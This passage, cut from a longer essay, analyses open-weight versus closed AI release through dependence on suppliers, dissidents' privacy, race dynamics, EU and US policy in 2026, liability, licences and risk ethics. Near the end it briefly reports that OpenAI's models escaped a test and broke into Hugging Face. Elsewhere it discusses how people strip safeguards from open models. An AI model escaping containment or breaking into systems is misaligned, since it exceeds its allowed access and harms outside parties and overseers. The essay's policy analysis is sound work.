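One incident cannot show how often closed models fail defenders. Hugging Face also earns its money from open models, and it has more hardware and expertise than most victims. One reader of its post asked whether a smaller model would be good enough for organisations that cannot afford such equipment. Trusted access could help them, since an approved defender would not need its own hardware. But they would have to join before an attack, and would still send confidential data to the supplier.

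### Dependence and domination

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, raise the price or withdraw the model, and users of Anthropic's models experienced all three within about six weeks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that keeping the best models closed will leave users and businesses reliant on a handful of firms. That article was written by an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Three providers already handle about 88% of the AI use that American businesses run through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026).

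The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination explains why dependence might be bad even if the supplier behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit discusses a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he pleases, but only while the master's mood lasts, so he has to keep the master happy. Pettit thought that the slave is still unfree. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

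- it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
- it can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account;
- it can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

By this standard, the government's power over Anthropic mattered even after the order ended. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of the government switching off its models at will could hinder the sale. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to new models and to assign staff to work with government testers. These may be sensible precautions, but the risk of a shutdown gave Anthropic a reason to offer them even if they weren't.

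Anthropic's users depend on the company in a similar way. Those outside the United States also depend on the US government, which they cannot vote out. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, wrote that this is why the suspension unnerved governments and companies around the world (Fortune, 2026).

The condition about arbitrary power still allows closed release in many cases. Most households depend on an electricity company that could cut them off, but few people think each household should therefore own a generator. Instead, laws can require the company to give notice and reasons, and a regulator can hear complaints. An AI developer could similarly promise notice before it withdraws a model and let an independent body hear appeals. Competition also protects customers who can switch easily, although a government could restrict every American supplier at once.

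Anthropic itself asked for this kind of protection. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By Hare's test, a company that demands this of a government should accept the same demand from its own users unless it can show a relevant difference. Anthropic could say that customers agree to a contract and can go elsewhere, while a company cannot easily leave its country. That may justify weaker protection for customers with good alternatives, but not a complete lack of protection.

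Users' dependence on a model also weakens the claim that release is the developer's prerogative. A developer that has never offered its model to anyone can say, following Mill, that it leaves people where they were. But if a developer encourages a hospital to build on its model and then withdraws the model, the hospital is worse off than if it had chosen another supplier. Even if nobody is entitled to the model at first, the developer takes on obligations by inviting people to rely on it.

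### Privacy for dissidents

Depending on closed models has the greatest consequences for people whose own government threatens them. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can later ask the company for them, and a rogue employee or a spy could steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, no company has her questions to hand over. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

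Gladstein has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation train activists to use AI. He reports that activists have used it to build online museums about political prisoners and apps for prisoners' families. These projects are evidence that dissidents benefit from AI, but he does not say how many used a model running on the activist's own machine. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Running a model privately also does not protect activists if the police seize their laptops.

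The digital-rights group Access Now makes a more qualified case. In its *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva a week after the order ended, the group asked developers to balance "necessary safeguards with meaningful openness". It wanted poorer countries to develop their own technical skills and stop depending on foreign expertise. It also said people need agency as well as access. This is close to Pettit's point, since a user may have excellent access to a model but no control over whether that access continues. The group warned that AI is making it much easier to watch and suppress protesters and journalists, and called for binding legal limits on surveillance technology.

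### Why people run models at home

Ordinary users have similar reasons for wanting control. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts into 56 topics. From 23 topics relevant to their questions, they selected about 130 of the most discussed posts, and one researcher sorted what people had written into themes.

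Members of the forum gave several reasons for using open models:

- **Reliability.** One member complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work.
- **Privacy.** One used a model in therapy and could not send patients' information to another company.
- **Cost.** One calculated that processing eight billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest hosted service.
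- **Fewer refusals.** Some wanted to write horror or erotic stories that closed models would not help with.

They also described serious drawbacks to open models, which were difficult to install, generally less capable, and often worse in languages other than English. One member calculated that a home computer would have to run at its limit for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's models. Whether local use saves money evidently depends on the task and the hardware.

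The study shows that people worried about unreliable suppliers well before the order of June 2026. It cannot show how common the worry is, because the forum attracts people who already like running their own models, and the researchers chose posts with many comments. Forum members also saw little risk in publishing weights and argued that there will always be bad actors. They are among the people who benefit most from open release, so their confidence is weak evidence about the risk to third parties.

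Some members accepted something like the prerogative version. One wrote of Llama that "it's not like Meta owes it to anyone", and asked others to be more grateful for what they got for free. This is a fair reply to someone who demands Meta's training data as a right, but it doesn't answer someone who was harmed by another person's use of the model, because the person harmed was given nothing.

### What users of open models still depend on

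A person who downloads a model no longer needs the developer's permission to run it, but most people have to rent the costly chips that a powerful model needs. The company renting out the chips can refuse, raise its price or withdraw, much as a model's developer can. The user can at least move the same model to another host, which is impossible with a closed model. In a piece published by the AI Now Institute (2026), Meredith Whittaker says that open-source software arguably spread power more widely, but that people wrongly assume open-source AI will do the same.

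The objection about hardware is weaker for users who need only a small, specialised model rather than a leading one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

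Users also depend on the developer when they lack information about a model's training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without this information, users cannot build the next version themselves and have to hope that the developer publishes one. Fully open models such as Olmo are rare, though a Swiss public consortium has released another.

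The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it will only replace its dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. The new dependence would be milder, because a hospital could keep using a model it had already downloaded even if the Chinese company stopped publishing new ones.

Even the supply of open models depends on a few powerful companies. When Jensen Huang briefly left as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, Gladstein describes fears that American support for open weights would shrink. Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the website where Gladstein says nobody can stop people from downloading models. If one executive's departure can threaten the future of open weights, users of open models still depend on other people's goodwill.

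The most serious difficulty is that open weights protect everyone's privacy equally. A secret policeman who sorts through protesters' messages with an open model he runs privately is as safe from outside scrutiny as Gladstein's dissident. He needs no foreign bank card, and no company can close his account. This matters little for China, which has its own AI companies, but open weights could give a smaller authoritarian state a model it may be unable to build itself. Pettit's idea applies here too, because the state's unchecked power over its citizens grows when no supplier can interrupt its surveillance.

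Closed release would not reliably protect these citizens either, since a developer might sell to their government or fail to notice how it was using the model. Whether the government or its citizens gain more from open weights probably varies by country and task. A police force can usually afford more computers than a dissident can, which favours the police in tasks such as reading millions of messages. The dissident may gain more from help with planning or writing, which needs only a laptop.

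### Four meanings of democratisation

People who favour open release often say that it democratises AI. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and four colleagues distinguished four things this can mean and noted that these sometimes conflict. The table applies their distinction to open weights.

| What becomes more democratic | Meaning | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Helps those who need privacy or cannot get a hosted service, but a free chatbot may reach more people |
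| Development | More people can help to build and adapt AI | Helps many people adapt models, though few can afford to train a leading one |
| Profits | More people share in the wealth that AI creates | Lowers prices, but owners of chips and data centres still earn a great deal |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Does little directly, and the developer usually decides alone whether to publish |

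Seger and her colleagues considered governance especially important because the people affected by AI need some way to settle conflicts between the other three aims. A company that publishes a dangerous model may widen its use and development while giving the public no say in whether to accept the danger. Withholding a model without consulting anyone is no more democratic, so a company cannot defend its choice as democratic merely because of how open or closed the model is.

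The distinction also explains why the June order was so unsatisfactory. Democratic control was weak even though an elected government had overruled a private company. The government acted through a private letter and published no reasons, so American voters had little basis for judging the decision, and most of the foreigners who lost access had no vote at all.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

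Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, examined another drawback of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Chatham House, a London think tank, recalls that he could then describe the leading developers as operating "with a high degree of openness". Bostrom expected openness to have mostly good effects in the short term, since it spreads useful technology, but he worried more about what would happen as developers came close to building very advanced AI.

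His concern was that openness about code and scientific methods helps the developers who are behind. Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and a safety measure would delay its work by d months. The developer can take the measure and stay ahead only if

d < L.

A developer with a 12-month lead can do six months of extra safety work and still be ahead. If openness cuts the lead to four months, the same work would put it two months behind. A developer that badly wants to be first may then skip the work, and so may its rivals.

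Bostrom wrote mainly about sharing methods and code, but publishing the weights can have a similar effect, because rivals can study a strong model and build on it. Mozilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Keeping models closed would remove only some of the pressure to move quickly, because closed developers also compete with each other. Bove describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a tight race to sell shares to the public.

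Bostrom's concern conflicts with the argument from domination. A company with a long lead has time to be careful, but it also has customers with nowhere else to go. When open models are close behind, those customers can leave, and the company has less time for safety work. Someone who worries more about losing control of AI will want a longer lead than someone who worries more about what a company or government would do with that lead.

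Some kinds of openness avoid much of this conflict. Bostrom thought developers should probably be open about their safety measures and goals, because this helps others build AI safely and does less to help them catch up. A developer can share both without publishing its weights.

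## Laws and standards for open-weight release

Developers made most of the decisions described so far without asking anyone's permission. Governments have begun to attach duties to release, but the European Union and the United States have taken very different approaches. Neither has settled who should be held responsible when someone misuses a published model and harms someone else.

### European duties for open models

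The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A company normally has to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The EU's AI Act waives the duties to document a model for regulators and for companies that build on it if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, even if it keeps the data private. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that forbids commercial use or restricts very large users doesn't qualify, which would exclude Meta's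 Llama licence.

The waived duties return if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most capable models and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model trained to find software flaws could be more useful to a hacker than a larger general one. The Commission can therefore designate models below the limit too.

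The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties apply to open and closed models alike, but open developers will struggle to report incidents that happen on other people's computers. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice takes account of this problem by encouraging open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

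The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment that banned nudification systems postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

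According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a company that adapts someone else's model can become responsible for it as a new provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether the company used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company could make a model much more dangerous and, by this test, owe none of a provider's duties.

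### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The United States has no comparable law. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted officials to collect evidence about marginal risk, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to act if the risk grew. President Biden had requested this advice in a 2023 order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

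Trump's officials generally favoured open models, but some wanted to keep Chinese ones out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans.

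The idea returned in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. He meant covert, industrial-scale copying, which he regarded as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

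An executive order in early June asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stressed that this was voluntary and that release did not depend on approval. The detailed framework followed in August. It excluded open models, and the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open weights later. To an outsider, the exclusion looked odd because open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

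*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Congress has also considered stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which would legally require them to take reasonable precautions against harming others. By 4 December, members had proposed three bills that would let a new regulator evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a review that began as voluntary became nearly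 compulsory within six months, without Congress passing a law.

### The July letter and the replies to it

Technology companies responded to the threat of restrictions with an open letter on 24 July. According to Fortune (2026), it had 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared it. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

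Microsoft's signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition spreads the gains from AI more widely. It also argues that customers can keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier. On safety, it says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. It asks the government to pay for computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

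They also admitted that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They did not say who should be responsible for what happens after release. They wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a service that its developer can correct. With published weights, however, thousands of people may have copied the model before any harm is demonstrated.

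Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to commit cyberattacks. He proposed mandatory safety tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

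Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly about facts. He did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as the most likely exception, since an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release. Tests would settle only part of the dispute, because they measure what a model can do, not how fast hospitals will respond to an outbreak. Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

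OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. But OpenAI signed the letter, though late, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on capability, limited to the few companies with the most advanced models (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He insisted that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

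In their stated positions, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly agree with each other and partly with their critics. They differ more over enforcement. According to Axios, Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

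### Who could answer for one attack

None of these documents traces a single harm from the developer to the victim. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. A small security firm downloads it from a hosting website, retrains it to refuse fewer requests, and sells the result as a tool for testing networks. One customer uses the tool to shut down a clinic's computers, and a patient who has never heard of the model misses her dialysis and becomes seriously ill.

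The table compares this with a second case, in which the security firm retrains a closed model through its developer's API, so every request passes through the developer's computers.

| Party | Control over the open model | Control over the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safety training, tests, and whether to publish | The same, plus filters, records of requests and the power to close accounts |
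| Security firm | Its own retraining and tests, and whom it sells to | The same, within limits set by the developer |
| Hosting website | Who can download the model there, and what warnings they see | Usually no separate party |
| Customer | The attack | The attack, unless the developer blocks it |

The customer deserves most of the blame in both cases, and a court could punish him. That may not help the patient, because the police may never find the customer, and he may have no money.

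With the open model, the security firm is the next most obvious party to hold responsible, because it chose to weaken the safeguards and profited from each sale. A court could reasonably expect it to test the retrained model, check that buyers had permission to attack the networks they named, and stop supplying anyone who lacked it. The hosting website knew less, so a court could expect it to show the developer's warnings and remove versions after a credible complaint, but could hardly expect it to examine every file users upload.

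The developer did not know the customer or the security firm, but it knew that somebody would probably retrain the model to refuse less, because this happens to most popular open models. It could therefore be held responsible for testing the model after such retraining, removing the most dangerous training material, and describing the remaining risks honestly. If it did all this and had good grounds for publishing, it would be hard to blame for the attack.

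The closed developer has fewer defences because it could have limited what the security firm could change, noticed thousands of requests aimed at a clinic, and closed the account. It would also have records that could lead the police to the customer. But the patient would depend on the developer to release those records, and she might have to sue to learn they existed.

The law has not caught up with these problems. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications of an open model as an open question. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, will settle part of it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It otherwise treats software as a product, and it makes a company that substantially modifies a product liable as if it had manufactured it. The patient could therefore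 try to sue the security firm without proving that it had been careless. She would still have to prove that the tool was defective, and the firm could argue that it worked exactly as designed.

### Whether responsibility follows control

The comparison relies on the principle that people are responsible for what they control. This is attractive partly because it is unfair to blame someone for an event they could not affect. The principle is also useful for preventing accidents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

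Taken literally, though, the principle would seem to let developers avoid responsibility by publishing their models' weights. A company that hosts its model is responsible for failing to stop an attack because it can stop one, but once it publishes the weights, it no longer can. Few people would accept this excuse from the owner of a dangerous dog who opened the gate and then said he couldn't control it.

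Philosophers deal with such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he could have chosen not to drink before driving. The open developer likewise had full control over whether to publish, so it should answer for that decision, judged by what it knew or should have found out at the time.

The comparison with the driver is unfair in one way, because drinking before driving has almost no benefit, while giving up control over a model is often the point of publishing it. A dissident who runs a model on a laptop is safer because the developer cannot watch, and after the order of June 2026 many customers valued a model that nobody could switch off. A car maker is a closer parallel. It gives up control of every car it sells, and most people think it should answer for faulty brakes but not for a buyer who drives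 into a crowd. It is harder to say which features of a model are like faulty brakes. Safeguards that fail in ordinary use clearly are, but the answer is less clear for safeguards that a determined person can remove, since nobody yet knows how to make them permanent.

Holding companies responsible for what they control can also discourage them from gaining or using control. A developer that reads its customers' requests learns about misuse and may be blamed for not acting, so it has a reason not to read them, just as the leader of the deepfake project avoided looking at his crash reports. A court can reduce this problem by asking what the company could easily have known. Holding open developers liable for everything others later do with their models would be too strict, because few universities or volunteers could then afford to publish anything.

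### Licences that restrict use

Some developers have tried to use licences to restrict what people do with a model after its release. The research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Anyone may use, change and share the model, but the licence forbids certain uses, such as harming minors, spreading falsehoods in order to hurt people, and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Stable Diffusion's first licence followed the same pattern.

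Licence terms are hard to enforce. The developer must first learn that someone has broken them, which is unlikely if the model runs on a private computer. It must then identify that person and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. Its legal claim may be weak, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer produces automatically. Without copyright, the licence is at most a contract, and a contract does not normally bind a person who got the model from someone else and agreed to nothing. The injured patient could not usually sue under the licence, because she was never a party to it.

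Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as a model spreads. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that users do not reliably keep them when uploading adapted versions to hosting websites. BLOOM's licence reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer cannot do that to a copy on a disconnected machine. Revoking the licence would end the user's permission to use the model but would not delete their copy.

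Such licences still affect people who intend to obey them. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because of the clause about medical advice, while a swindler will ignore the licence, which is a poor result for a measure meant to prevent harm. The best argument for use restrictions is that they let a hosting website remove an adapted version without arguing about ethics, and make it harder for a business such as the security firm to claim that it did not know what the developer had forbidden.

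### Two proposals for deciding what to release

Precautions before release matter more if nobody can enforce much afterwards. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a scheme of roughly four steps in which developers earn openness by demonstrating safety.

1. Government AI safety institutes work with specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to describe specific threats. They then agree on tests and on thresholds for unacceptable risk.
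2. The developer runs these tests before it publishes anything. It might present the results as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the evidence supports a precise claim about safety.
3. The result determines the form of release. Most models can still be fully open. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only approved researchers may download it, or they may use it in a closed environment without handling the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the model private.
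4. The tiers change as better safeguards and ways of tracing copies become available.

The middle tier uses an approach from medicine, where UK Biobank gives health data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. Approved researchers would risk their careers by leaking a model, but one leak is enough to make it fully public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. The closed environment is therefore safer, though less useful to someone who needs to examine a model's internal workings. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for others to set, and governments have not agreed on any.

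Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3. The six-stage framework covers only open models near the frontier.

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers deliberate misuse and accidents, such as a flaw in one model that spreads to the many products built on it.
2. **Set thresholds.** Four things matter: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after expert retraining, and how well society can cope. The first three determine the danger, and a model crosses the threshold when they outpace the fourth.
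3. **Analyse the model.** Testers with full access attack and retrain it to find the worst case, then compare it with what people can already get.
4. **Evaluate.** The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It may publish a green model in full. A yellow one needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished while the developer reassesses it.
5. **Reduce the risks.** Measures that work before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, get priority because users cannot easily undo them.
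6. **Govern.** Developers, adapters and hosting websites each set up their own checks, since the developer's do not travel with the weights.

Because of the second stage, an open model reaches the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, which has filters and account checks that reduce the danger. The framework's answer also depends on conditions outside the model, so a model too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable once hospitals have repaired their software.

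The framework gives no numbers for any of this and calls for a "holistic judgment", which the developer would apparently make about its own product. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped write the framework. They leave out the risk of losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but Greenblatt thought that publishing certain future models would increase that risk.

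Özcan and colleagues reject the idea that a developer may publish simply because openness is its culture, and so do Tse and colleagues. But Tse and colleagues also write that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because they differ in their tolerance for risk. This is certainly right as a prediction, but using it as a rule for deciding would make release depend on the developer's preference again, and the patient at the clinic has no reason to care how much risk the developer will accept on her behalf.

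### What say the exposed people should have

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to the usual method of deciding when it is acceptable to expose other people to risk, which is to add up the benefits and subtract the expected harms. Suppose releasing a model would earn businesses $100 million and carry a 10% chance of doing $500 million of damage to hospital patients. The expected harm is $50 million, so the release has a net expected benefit of $50 million. The patients might still object to bearing the danger for somebody else's profit.

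Hansson starts by assuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If this right had no exceptions, nobody could drive a car. He therefore allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from traffic because they also benefit from ambulances, deliveries and their own journeys, and because the same rules bind all drivers.

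Hansson and Hélène Hermansson (2007) turned this outlook into a set of questions about the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide. A decision looks worst when the exposed people gain little, know little and have no influence, while those who decide also profit. The patient at the clinic is close to this position. The developer made the decision and gained customers or prestige. The patient may have benefited indirectly if her clinic used open models to find flaws in its own systems, but nobody told her about the risk or asked her opinion.

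This does not mean she should have a veto. A single release could expose millions of people to risk, and Hansson recognises that a society in which anyone could block any risk would come to a halt. A weaker and more realistic demand is that someone who represents exposed people should help set the thresholds, whether through an elected legislature or the kind of citizens' assembly Greenblatt had in mind. Officials or companies would also have to publish their reasons, so a secret review framework is not enough, even if the reviewers are careful.

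A fund could also compensate people harmed in attacks that use AI models, without requiring them to identify the attacker. Companies that receive oil by sea already pay into international funds for victims of tanker spills, and developers of the most capable models could do the same for victims of these attacks. A fund would not prevent attacks, and money is a poor remedy for organ damage or death, but those who profit from the risk would pay for some of the harm.

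Hansson's test has a serious weakness: its result depends on how one describes the system. If the system is "modern technology", nearly everyone benefits and almost any release will pass. If it is the release of one hacking model, the patient may gain nothing from it. Supporters of open weights could reasonably choose something in between, such as a practice in which open models help both attackers and defenders but leave most people safer overall. The July letter makes a similar argument, which would pass the test if it were true and the remaining danger did not fall mainly on people who are already worse off.

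The same demands apply to closed developers. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the company had exposed outsiders to a risk without asking them, even though it had not published the models. National elections would not be enough in either case, because a model that an American or Chinese company released under its own country's rules can harm a patient in Kenya.

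### The reply that precaution favours large companies

Critics of precaution think that rules meant to protect bystanders will mostly protect dominant companies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", Axios reported. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but agreed that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

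The economic part of this argument is strong. If an independent safety review cost $5 million, it would take 5% of a $100 million budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. A large company can also employ lawyers and wait months for approval. If a small company gives up, its customers lose a cheaper product and may come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off.

Anthropic and Lehane both answer that the rules should cover only the most capable models. This would spare most start-ups and universities for now, but not a small company that comes close to the frontier, which is the kind of competitor large companies have most reason to fear. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours usually protect a company from liability if it takes certain precautions, so a small developer would know in advance what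 it had to do.

The same tests would also affect open and closed models differently. A closed model can pass because of its filters, while a sound test of an open model must assume that someone has removed them, so more open models would fail. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a closed developer calls the rules neutral, but it does not make the rules unfair, because the difference between the models is real.

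There are powerful companies on both sides of the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents computers to the businesses that use them. According to The Decoder, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. A government that distrusts both sides could pay for the tests itself and choose the testers, which would remove most of the cost to small developers. It would also need enough testers to avoid long queues, since a delay of several months would hurt a start-up far more than it would hurt Google.
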